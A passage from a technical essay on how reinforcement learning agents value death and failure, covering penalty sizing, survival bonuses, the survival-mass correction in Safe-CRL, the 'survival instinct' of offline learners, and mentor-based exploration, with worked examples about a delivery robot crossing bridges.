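A penalty for death can also be too small when the agent loses reward for every step it stays alive. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that is one step from an unsafe state and two steps from its goal, and that loses 1 point of reward per step. The agent does best by entering the unsafe state unless the penalty there is more than 2. The paper's formula for a sufficient penalty gives a larger value when the agent might need longer to finish, and when its choices have less effect on whether it finishes safely.

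A delay between the fatal mistake and the death also raises the penalty needed, because discounting shrinks it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a lower bound for a penalty C that the agent pays on every step after failing:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and H is the maximum number of steps between the mistake and the failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, C must exceed 0.67 if H is 10 and 168 if H is 100.

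*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that some finite penalty is enough if failure follows a fatal mistake within a bounded time, and that larger penalties then work equally well in theory. The proof covers environments without chance, where the agent can avoid failure completely. The bridge robot can't make deliveries without some risk of failure, so too large a penalty stops it from delivering.

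A large penalty can also make learning harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that agents with larger penalties took longer to learn in a small grid world with lava. Knox and colleagues discuss the worry that a car might correctly learn that it drives too badly for driving to be worth the risk, and then never move or improve. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car gets better.

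### Changing the reward range

A designer can instead make life more valuable by adding a constant to every reward the agent receives while it is alive. Researchers who train simulated walkers call this a survival bonus. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and 1 worked best. Without a bonus, the characters struggled to discover how to walk, and with too large a bonus they balanced on the spot instead of walking.

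Learning to avoid falls can have the same effect without such a bonus. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that robots trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tend to stop in front of the obstacle. To counter this, it adds a reward for moving at close to the commanded speed.

Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows a simulated pendulum whose episodes end if it strays too far from upright. When every step carried a penalty, the learner could settle on driving the pendulum out of bounds, which ended the episode and the penalties.

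The right sign for the rewards depends on what ends an episode. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents that received only positive rewards never finished their tasks, because finishing would have stopped the rewards. Agents that received only negative rewards did well when success was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, these agents ended them quickly but succeeded less often.

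Designers often give the agent hints, which are extra rewards for progress, and these can also change what death is worth. In one standard method the hints cancel out, so they don't affect the best policy, but *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when an episode ends, a term remains that depends on where it ended. If the robot gets a hint worth 1 point for each metre of the bridge and falls after nine metres, it keeps nearly 9 points. The designer can prevent this by setting the hint value of every final state to zero, which takes the points back when the robot falls.

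### Limiting the probability of death

A third option is to leave the rewards alone and limit how often the agent may die. Suppose the designer wants at most a 1% chance of death per round in the version of the safe-or-risky game with 2 subtracted. The best policy is then to play risky with a 10% chance each round. No penalty reliably produces this policy, because the agent always plays risky if the penalty is below 29, always plays safe if it is above 29, and has no preference at exactly 29, where it might do anything. Massiani and colleagues make this point with a similar example.

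The agent in this game takes all the risk it is allowed, because extra risk always brings more reward. Even with a limit of 1% per round, the risk accumulates, as it did on the 1% bridge. Safety guarantees can weaken even faster. *SPoRt* (2025) starts with a bound on the chance that a tested policy will break a safety rule, then multiplies it by α^T to get a bound for a new policy, where T is the maximum length of an episode and α controls how far the new policy may depart from the tested one. If α is 1.05, the bound grows by a factor of 1.6 over 10 steps and 132 over 100, so a tested bound of 1% would rise above 100% for the longer episode and be uninformative.

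An algorithm may also exceed the limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave two constraint-based methods a limit of zero in a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode, but both still collided fairly often. The researchers' own method, which learns a penalty during training, failed far less often but earned less reward.

Both a penalty and a limit depend on the agent's estimate of the danger. The bridge robot remembers no collapses, so if it estimates the risk from their frequency in its memory, it will get zero. Even a penalty of a million then has no effect, because it is multiplied by zero, and the estimated risk is within any limit.

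## Correcting a learner when failures are recorded

If the owner runs the robot's learning program on a server that logs every fall, the robot's estimate of the danger can rise above zero. The simplest correction is to keep the failed episodes and let the learner update on them like any others. In the safe-or-risky game, one risky round in ten gives the learner a target of 0, the other nine give it 2 + 0.95V, and its estimate settles around the correct value of 12.4.

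The owner can get the same answer without any details of the deaths, as long as she has counted them. By the identity for survivors' returns, she only has to multiply the reward and the discount factor by the chance of surviving, which is 0.9 for risky play. A constant chance of death therefore has the same effect on future rewards as a lower discount factor.

A shared count is especially useful when deaths are rare. If the owner sends 1,000 robots across bridges with a 1% chance of a fall, about ten fall on the first morning, and she can give the other robots' learners a survival probability of about 99%. Those learners can then reach the correct value of 9.08 without their own robots falling.

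### When to divide by the chance of survival

Statisticians often correct for missing records by *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each surviving record 1/p times, where p was its chance of survival. Suppose the owner sends out 500 new robots, of which 80% survive the month, and 500 old ones, of which 20% survive. New robots use 1 unit of charge per crossing and old ones use 3, so the fleet average is 2. The 400 new and 100 old survivors average only 1.4. Counting each new survivor 1.25 times and each old survivor five times restores both groups to 500 and the average to 2.

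This works if the old robots that survived used about as much charge as the old robots that fell. But it gives the wrong answer if the owner wants to know what risky play is worth. Suppose 90 of 100 risky rounds end in survival, and the learner counts each of those 1/0.9 times. The weighted data are then equivalent to 100 rounds that all paid 2, so its estimate is 40 again. The weighting has replaced ten deaths with ten successes, which would be right only if a faulty disk had wiped those ten records.

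Inverse-probability weighting also fails when no one survives. If every old robot falls, there are no records of old robots to weight, and computing 1/p would mean dividing by zero. Very low chances of survival are nearly as bad. If each old robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 does. If one does, it counts as 1,000 old robots, twice as many as set out, and its battery largely determines the average for the whole fleet. Multiplying by the survival probability avoids this problem. An action that always kills has a survival probability of 0, so its future value is 0 regardless of what the survivors of other actions received.

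### How contrastive learning divides by mistake

*Contrastive reinforcement learning*, a method for learning to reach goals, does this kind of division, though nobody intended it to. The agent receives a goal, such as a position on a map, but no reward for making progress. It learns from its earlier runs which actions lead where. For each state and action in its records, the method picks a random later moment from the same run and treats the place the agent had reached by then as a goal that the action can lead to. It uses places from other runs as contrasting examples. A network called the *critic* learns to give higher scores to the places the agent reached than to the contrasting examples, and the agent chooses actions that score well for its current goal.

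With γ = 0.99, each step is 1% less likely to be picked than the one before. If the agent falls after ten steps, about 90% of the probability belongs to moments after the fall. The standard method can't use those moments, so it shares their probability among the ten steps before the fall. This rescaling, which Li, Duan and colleagues identified as the fault in *Arrive and Survive*, divides each step's probability by the run's survival mass, which is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

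Suppose the agent can rush to a goal in five steps, stay there for five more and then fall. It can also walk there carefully in 100 steps and stay for the remaining 900 steps of the episode.

| | Rushing | Walking carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Survival mass | 9.6% | 100% |
| Discounted share of time at the goal | 4.7% | 36.6% |
| The same share after rescaling | 48.7% | 36.6% |

The true value of walking is almost eight times that of rushing, but the critic learns to assign a higher value to rushing. Li, Duan and colleagues prove that the rescaling never underestimates an action's value, and that it overestimates most when a run is short.

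They expect this to cause two problems in training. An agent may learn to reach its goal and then crash immediately. It may also never learn to reach the goal, because nearly all its early runs are short and the critic treats them as strong examples of what to do. Li, Duan and colleagues call this "catastrophic failure bootstrapping".

The Safe-CRL method puts the survival mass back in two places. It multiplies each record's contribution to the critic's training loss by the run's survival mass, so a ten-step run counts about a tenth as much as a full-length one. When the agent chooses an action, the method adds the logarithm of that action's survival mass to the critic's score.

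To see why it needs both, suppose an action leads half the time to the rush and half the time to a full-length run that never reaches the goal. Its true value is half of the rush's 4.66%, or 2.33%. The standard critic averages 48.7% and 0% to get 24.4%. With the mass-weighted loss, the critic gets 4.25%, the share of the agent's *surviving* time spent at the goal. Multiplying this by the action's survival mass, 54.8%, gives the true value of 2.33%. Because the critic's scores are logarithms, multiplying by the survival mass means adding its logarithm. The theory therefore requires the added term to have a weight of exactly 1.

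A small extra network estimates the survival mass by predicting whether the agent will still be alive at a randomly chosen later moment. It can learn this from a single bit that records whether the agent failed. If an action kills the agent immediately, the run has no later place that the critic could use as a goal, so the critic skips that record. The small network still learns from it that the survival mass was zero. Li, Duan and colleagues considered treating failure as another place the agent can end up. They decided against it because the same failure would appear in many runs, which would complicate the choice of contrasting examples, and because nobody would ever tell the agent to go there.

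The researchers tested Safe-CRL on 12 simulated tasks against Scaling-CRL, the same method without the correction. In two tasks, a point-like robot or a car had to avoid obstacles. In the others, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid had to reach a goal, sometimes through a maze or around pits, without falling. They made the ground slippery and weakened the humanoid's joints to make falls more likely. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the results are averages over five training runs.

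| Task | Method | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Scaling-CRL | 1.9 | 555 | 81.6% |
| | Safe-CRL | 2.0 | 632 | 83.0% |
| Ant Goal | Scaling-CRL | 277 | 422 | 87.2% |
| | Safe-CRL | 684 | 911 | 81.0% |
| Ant Big Maze | Scaling-CRL | 122 | 300 | 62.4% |
| | Safe-CRL | 371 | 768 | 51.8% |
| Humanoid Goal | Scaling-CRL | 22 | 146 | 60.9% |
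| | Safe-CRL | 266 | 386 | 78.5% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | Scaling-CRL | 8 | 112 | 30.8% |
| | Safe-CRL | 474 | 647 | 66.7% |

On average, Safe-CRL agents survived longer and spent more time at the goal on all 12 tasks, although on Point Goal the difference in time at the goal was smaller than the variation between runs. They reached the goal at least once in more episodes on seven tasks and in fewer on the other five. Even with the correction, the humanoid in Humanoid Goal survived for only 386 steps on average.

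Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the logarithm. In a smaller version of Humanoid Goal, the uncorrected agent spent 14 steps at the goal. The mass-weighted loss alone raised this to 28, the logarithm alone to 289, and the two together to 297. This makes sense because the mass-weighted loss still doesn't account for how likely each action is to kill the agent.

The correction added only 2.8% to the training time. Agents with 8-layer networks and the correction matched or beat agents with 64-layer networks without it on all ten tasks where the researchers compared them. The correction helped more when agents had something left to do after reaching a goal. In Car Goal, it lengthened survival by 18.3% when a new goal appeared after each success, but by only 2.2% when the goal stayed where it was.

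### The logarithm of survival as a reward

An agent whose only aim is to stay alive could use a logarithm like this as its entire reward. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derived such a reward from the chance of surviving many steps in a row. If the agent's chances of surviving three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards and not a product, but log 0.9 + log 0.8 + log 0.5 = log 0.36. Yoshida therefore sets the reward for each step to:

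r = log P(alive at the next step | present state)

A step without danger earns 0, a 1% chance of death costs 0.01, and a 50% chance of death costs 0.69.

When the agent's path depends on chance, its average return is a lower bound on the logarithm of its chance of survival, so maximising the average return can favour a policy that survives less often. Suppose one policy always leads to a path with a 50% chance of survival, while another leads half the time to a path with a 99% chance and half the time to one with a 10% chance. The second policy survives more often, 54.5% of the time, but its average return is −1.16, compared with −0.69 for the first, so the agent chooses the first. Li, Duan and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it averages the survival mass over the possible futures before taking the logarithm.

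A step that is certain to kill the agent is a problem here too, because log 0 is minus infinity. A policy with even a tiny chance of reaching such a step would have a return of minus infinity, however well it did otherwise. Yoshida assumes that the agent always has some chance of surviving.

These rewards are never positive, so valuing death at zero can make it attractive. Suppose the agent will soon have to take a step that it survives only 10% of the time, which has a reward of −2.30. Taking a needless 50% risk first should lower its total to −0.69 − 2.30, or about −3.00. But if the rewards stop when the agent dies, it receives the −2.30 only half the time, and its expected total is −0.69 − 1.15 = −1.84. That is higher than the −2.30 it would get without the needless risk, so the risk looks like an improvement.

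Yoshida's derivation avoids this by adding up the logarithms for a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent is still alive. The reward already includes a penalty for the danger, and stopping the penalties at death would partly cancel it. Treating a death as a time limit and adding the value of continuing is a mistake with ordinary rewards, but with this reward the formula requires it.

Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid with food and poison. The agent's battery lost a point at every step, and the agent was most likely to survive when the battery had 60 points left. Food added five points, poison halved the chance of surviving the next step, and the agent had to learn which was which. An agent that acted at random typically died within 25 steps. The trained agent lived much longer, kept its battery near 60 and usually ate no poison, although it never received a positive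 reward for eating.

This test was very small and assumed that the exact chance of survival was known at every step. Yoshida suggests that evolution might give an animal this knowledge. The bridge robot's owner would have to estimate that chance from her log of falls.

### Treating broken rules as a chance of death

Safe-CRL needs failures that end the episode. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the same multiplication for rules that an agent can break and survive, such as a limit on the force its legs put on the ground. If an action breaks the rules by an amount c, the learner pretends that the agent goes on with probability:

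α = e^(−λc)

Here λ sets how heavily the learner weights violations. The learner multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by α, just as the owner multiplied them by 0.9 for risky play.

For example, an agent that receives 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.95 has a value of 20. If λ is 0.2 and the agent breaks a rule by 0.5 only at the first step, α is about 0.905 for that step and the value falls to 18.1. If it breaks the rule by 0.5 at every step, the value falls to 6.4.

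As with real death, adding a constant to every reward makes survival more attractive. Milosevic and colleagues use this to enforce a minimum chance of survival. They prove that a fixed penalty for missing the minimum gives the agent the same best policy as adding the same amount to every reward. When they trained simulated humans to walk, the reward was 1 minus effort, and the 1 encouraged survival enough that they didn't have to search for a penalty.

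Milosevic and colleagues' largest simulated human had 90 muscles. They compared their method with one that adjusts its penalty for effort during training, and measured how much of each walking cycle fell within the normal range for people. The two methods' best scores were close, at 62.9% and 64.6%. Their method reached its best score after 21 million training steps, and the other after 90 million. These step counts are a rough guide to speed, because each comes from only three training runs and from whichever point in training scored highest. They also report that training was much more stable with their method.

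Their method works less well when the designer wants to limit the total amount of rule-breaking. With λ at 0.2, a run with total violations of 20 has a 1.8% chance of surviving to the end, and one with total violations of 40 has a 0.03% chance. Doubling the total therefore lowers the chance of survival by less than two percentage points. Milosevic and colleagues show that two policies can have the same chance of survival by this measure even if one breaks the rules far more than the other.

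This mattered in some of their tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with limits on total cost. On one task, in which a car had to press buttons, one of their algorithms either exceeded the limit or earned very little reward, depending on λ. On another, neither algorithm met the limit after a million steps. One did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3 against a limit of 25, but the cost varied a lot between runs. A low α also only makes an action unattractive, so the agent can still take it.

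### The survival instinct

A contrastive learner gives short runs too much weight. A pessimistic offline learner can have the opposite bias and avoid whatever the agent did in short runs, even without being told that they ended badly. Li, Misra and colleagues named this bias the "survival instinct". It explains why their simulated one-legged robot could hop well after learning from rewards that were zero, random or reversed.

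Suppose every recorded reward is zero, and the learner assumes that it will receive −1 per step forever if it leaves the situations covered by the data. With a discount factor of 0.95, leaving the data is worth −1/0.05 = −20. One recorded run stops after ten steps and another after 100. Following the short run is worth 0.95¹⁰ × (−20) = −12.0, and following the long one is worth 0.95¹⁰⁰ × (−20) = −0.1. The learner therefore prefers the long run, even though both runs contain only zero rewards.

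Now suppose someone has reversed the rewards, so that each step upright earns a reward of −0.5. The short run is worth −16.0 and the long one −10.1, so the learner still prefers to stay up, because it assumes a lower reward per step outside the data than any recorded in it. If it assumed only −0.2 per step outside the data, the short run would be worth −6.4 and the long one −10.0, and the learner would prefer to fall.

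This also explains why Li, Misra and colleagues removed the final step of each fall from the data. If the data included the fall as a terminal state worth zero, the short run with reversed rewards would be worth −4.0, and falling would be the best way to avoid further negative rewards. Without that step, the learner treats whatever follows the end of the run as unknown and probably very bad. The missing step therefore acts as a penalty for falling and implicitly rewards survival.

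They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. These are the scores for the hopping robot with ATAC, one of the most pessimistic, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Source of the data | Data's own score | True rewards | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Many policies of varied skill | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
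| Random actions | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |

In the mediocre policy's recordings, the robot stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a maximum of 1,000. After ATAC learned from this data, the average was 808 steps with the true rewards and 998 with the reversed ones. In this dataset, a run's score was almost proportional to its length.

Some of the wrong rewards' advantage in the table arose because ATAC's data included the falls only when it learned from the true rewards. When the researchers removed those falls, ATAC's score with true rewards rose from 84.8 to 88.1 on the mediocre policy's data and from 5.6 to 18.8 on the random data. On the random data, zero and random rewards then did about as well as true ones, and only reversed rewards were still clearly ahead.

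Li, Misra and colleagues also used the true rewards to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, trying up to four settings and keeping the one that scored best. Someone without the true rewards couldn't tune the algorithms this way and might get worse results.

### When the survival instinct misleads

The effect depends on how pessimistic the algorithm is. When CQL, another offline algorithm, learned to make a two-legged robot walk from a mediocre policy's data, it scored 81.4 with true rewards but no more than 14.5 with any of the wrong ones. With the hopping data from many policies, removing the falls cut CQL's score from 79.7 to 4.4, even with true rewards. The researchers suspect that training became unstable without any final states. Deleting failures to make an agent cautious is therefore a bad idea when the reward signal is good.

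Even a sufficiently pessimistic learner needs data in which survival is a good guide to success. Li, Misra and colleagues prove that such a learner approximately maximizes the recorded reward among only the policies that stay within the data, which is a different problem from the one it was given. The reward hardly matters if all of those policies are good, but if the data contain many ways to survive, the learner needs a correct reward to choose between them. With data from many policies, ATAC kept the hopping robot up for more than 900 steps whichever wrong reward it used, but the robot scored much lower than it did with the true reward.

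The third robot, a simulated cheetah, runs for 1,000 steps in every episode, however badly it runs, so episode length carries no information about how well it is doing. When trained with wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better than the data they had learned from, or than a policy that copied that data.

A preference for long runs can be harmful if success ends a recording. Suppose recording stops when a robot arm opens a drawer, but continues for 500 steps if the arm never finds the handle. A learner that avoids the ends of runs would learn to miss the handle. Li, Misra and colleagues dealt with this in 15 robot-arm tasks by marking success as a final state that lasts forever, and running out of time as an ordinary interruption. When trained with wrong rewards, their two most pessimistic algorithms then generally matched or beat simple copying. They note that the usual version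 of these tasks doesn't mark success this way, so all its runs have the same length and the advantage mostly disappears.

Someone who wants a cautious agent could also remove the unsafe steps from the data on purpose. Li, Misra and colleagues tried this on 16 Safety Gymnasium datasets by deleting every step that carried a safety cost and then running ordinary offline algorithms. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets. The best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset, trained on all the data, stayed within the limit on seven. However, in tasks where the robot had to move in circles, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Li, Misra and colleagues also prove that a pessimistic learner trained only on safe data will probably stay safe if there is enough data, enough pessimism and a safe policy that never leaves the data. Wang and colleagues' offline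 learner still had collisions after training only on successful trips.

The survival instinct also complicates comparisons between algorithms. If an algorithm scores 94 when trained with every reward set to zero, a score of 85 with the true rewards is not evidence that it has learned to use them. Li, Misra and colleagues therefore recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. They also warn that the same effect can preserve a bad habit in the data, such as a social bias, because an agent that tends to stay within the data may ignore a corrected reward.

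## Learning about fatal actions without taking them

The corrections for logged failures work only if a server, an owner or something else that outlasts the robot keeps a record of its falls. Without that record, the data will still lack those falls however many more crossings the robot makes.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no information about which is which, so it can only guess. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, for instance because somebody resets it after every episode.

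### Why curiosity kills the agent

A *trap* is a set of states that the agent can't leave once it has entered. Death is a trap, and so is a ditch that the robot can't climb out of, even if its camera and memory still work. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) ask what happens to an agent that explores enough to learn any environment when the world contains traps. They allow every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Nobody resets the agent, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they scale values so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1.

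An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the following gap shrinks to zero with probability 1:

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

Here h is the agent's history so far, V^π(h) is the value of continuing with its own policy π, and V\*(h) is the value of continuing with the best possible policy. For *weak* asymptotic optimality, only the average gap between these two values over time has to shrink to zero.

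This standard is modest because it compares the agent's performance only with what is still possible from its current position. A robot stuck in a ditch meets it because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this standard is dangerous. Under an assumption they call "No Heaven", a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, make any given event either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. They call an agent in the second case "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capability to become unable to destroy itself. For example, a delivery robot without wheels can't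 drive off a bridge or deliver parcels.

To see how the proof works, suppose the robot passes a cliff every day, and driving over the edge destroys it with probability at least ε. Suppose also that it survives driving over the edge n times (n can be zero) and never does it again. Now suppose a second environment is identical to the real one until the robot drives over the edge once more, after which it receives the maximum reward forever. This is absurd, but a program could generate it, so the guarantee of optimality has to cover it.

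As long as the robot stays away from the edge, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. But in the second environment, driving over the edge is always worth 1, while the robot's policy stays below 1 by a margin that never shrinks to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot must therefore drive over the edge again. Since the argument works for every n, it must do so infinitely often unless it dies or loses access to the edge.

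The chance of surviving N such attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. If ε is 1%, this bound is about 5% after 300 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the result covers dangers that remain available for a positive share of the time.

The No Heaven assumption rules out environments where the agent's value can approach 1. An agent that received nearly the maximum reward forever would gain almost nothing in the imagined environment, so it could safely stop exploring. The assumption still allows the maximum reward now and then. Cohen and colleagues review three existing asymptotically optimal agents, and all three try everything whether or not the assumption holds. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced one of them, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

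### Giving up the guarantee

We can't tell from the theorem when the agent will die, and the owner might retire her robot long before then. The theorem also applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment, so a designer can avoid it by accepting a weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

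AIXI, the idealised agent from the discussion of death as missing probability, doesn't have the guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show why with a smaller Bayesian agent. Its safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Its other action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to that date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the other action once at the start and switching to the safe action if the reward is 0 is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action.

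Suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and receives 0. It now gives only a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever yield a reward. If the action never does, another try reduces the agent's remaining value by a tenth, so trying again is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. The agent does better by taking its 1/2, so it never learns whether the action can yield a reward.

It would be even more sensible for the agent to stop trying an action that could kill it. But its beliefs about the action would then stay the same unless it could learn about the action in some other way.

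### Simulators and learned models

A simulator lets the robot fall any number of times, but somebody has to program how often the bridge collapses. If the owner enters 1% and the true figure is 5%, the robot will learn that crossing every day is worth 9.08 when it is worth 6.55. More simulated falls will reduce the uncertainty in the robot's estimate but won't correct this error.

The agent can instead learn a model from its own experience. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) introduces a method called Survive and tests it on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. An episode fails if the pole tilts by 15 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre.

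After each failure, the method gives danger scores to the last few states, working backwards from the final one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the scores are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. It adds an equal number of random earlier states with a score of 0 and trains a network to predict the score of any state. Before each move, other networks predict the state each available action would lead to, and the agent picks the action whose predicted state has the lowest danger score.

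Survive learned the task in far fewer steps than the standard methods used for comparison, and the agent succeeded without visiting every dangerous state. But the method initially treats every action as safe, so the agent had to drop the pole to learn anything about danger. A learned model can therefore reduce the number of deaths, but here the agent still had to fail sometimes to learn. CartPole, the only task tested, is also very simple.

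### How many deaths reveal a 1% risk?

The robot can also learn from what happened to other robots, if someone kept count. Suppose each crossing has a 1% chance of ending in a fatal fall, and the owner replaces every robot that falls. The chance of no falls in n crossings is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299, so she needs 299 crossings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. On average, about three robots will fall in those 299 crossings.

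One fall proves that the risk isn't zero, but it says little about its size. If the owner would accept a risk of 0.5% but not 1%, she has to tell the two apart. Each fall favours 1% by 2 to 1, while each safe crossing favours 0.5% very slightly, by 0.995/0.99. After 1,600 crossings with 16 falls, the evidence favours 1% by:

2¹⁶ × (0.99/0.995)¹⁵⁸⁴ ≈ 22

| What the owner wants to know | Crossings needed | Expected deaths |
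|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk is above zero (95% chance of seeing a fall) | 299 | 3 |
| Whether the risk is 1% or 0.5% (about 22 to 1) | 1,600 | 16 |
| The risk to within a fifth of its true size (95% confidence) | 9,500 | 95 |

If the owner compared a risk of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, the numbers of crossings in the table would all be about ten times higher, but the numbers of deaths would stay about the same. The precision of her estimate depends mainly on the number of deaths, so a rarer danger takes longer to measure and still kills about as many.

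If the robots were going to cross anyway, she only has to record what happens. But the deaths have to be relevant. If the robots that fell were heavier, or their bridges older, she may learn little from their deaths about the next robot.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor who knows the bridges could tell the robot which ones to avoid before any robot falls. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out how often an agent would have to ask. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so its overall chance is the product of the payoffs.

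Small risks add up over many rounds, as they did on the 1% bridge. The researchers therefore want the *total* chance of catastrophe, beyond what the mentor would have risked, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

In general, an agent can't both ask its mentor for help rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 30,000 equal sections, each with its own right answer. If the agent may ask 3,000 times in a million rounds, at least 90% of the sections stay unexplored, and there it can only guess. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 120,000, but about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

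Two assumptions together make the problem solvable. The first is *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This isn't enough by itself, because the example with 30,000 sections satisfies it too. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes.

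The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and usually follows one with a high weight. It queries the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. The weights make mistakes rare, and querying in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake.

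The number of questions grows quickly with the number of features needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions with one feature and 720,000 with ten. With ten features, the mentor could therefore have to answer in 72% of rounds, which would save little work compared with controlling the robot directly.

This algorithm avoids catastrophe but doesn't try to earn reward, so a robot that stayed at home would meet its goal if the mentor did the same. In their 2025 paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much per step as its mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps. Their result covers environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same place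 and act separately, so an agent in a ditch no longer counts as a success. They still need local generalization, and the number of features is still a problem.

Cohen and colleagues had already designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor act for it. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. This guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because a trapped Mentee can match a mentor placed in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

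The experiment placed Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor or the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act in about 7% of steps.

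A mentor who can recognise danger could veto bad actions, and Cohen and colleagues think this is better where it works. But people avoid many dangerous actions only because they would never think of them. A mentor who avoids danger this way is safe to imitate, but might fail to veto a dangerous plan that the robot came up with.

### Knowing how the danger works

The robot doesn't need a mentor if it knows why bridges collapse. If the robot and its parcel weigh 250 kg and the bridge can hold only 200 kg, the robot can rule out crossing without ever having crossed a bridge. But someone must have worked out the limit, perhaps after earlier collapses, and the robot will rely on that limit even if it is wrong.

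Less detailed knowledge can also help. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent without a mentor that can always do nothing, for a reward of 0, or carry out a policy it has already learned. The policy can earn at most 1 per round but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation and that its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

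For example, suppose the policy earns 0.5 in the most familiar situation and its reward can change by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance from there. At a distance of 8, the agent can lose at most 0.3, which it can earn back later. At a distance of 1,000, it could lose 99.5. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore acts only within a trusted region around the most familiar situation, and avoids parts of that region that have already proved harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds left. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, the average gap between the agent's reward and that of the best possible choices goes to zero.

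They also prove that some caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a good result, because acting could be ruinous and doing nothing could waste a reward in every round.

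I think the assumption about gradual change is the weakest part of this approach. A bridge may hold 200 kg and collapse at 201 kg. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss a similar case, where the risk of cancer might jump once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be very different in a good description of the situation. The agent would need only a way to tell how far the present situation is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But to build a reliable measure of distance, someone may have to know where the danger begins, which is what the agent was supposed to learn.

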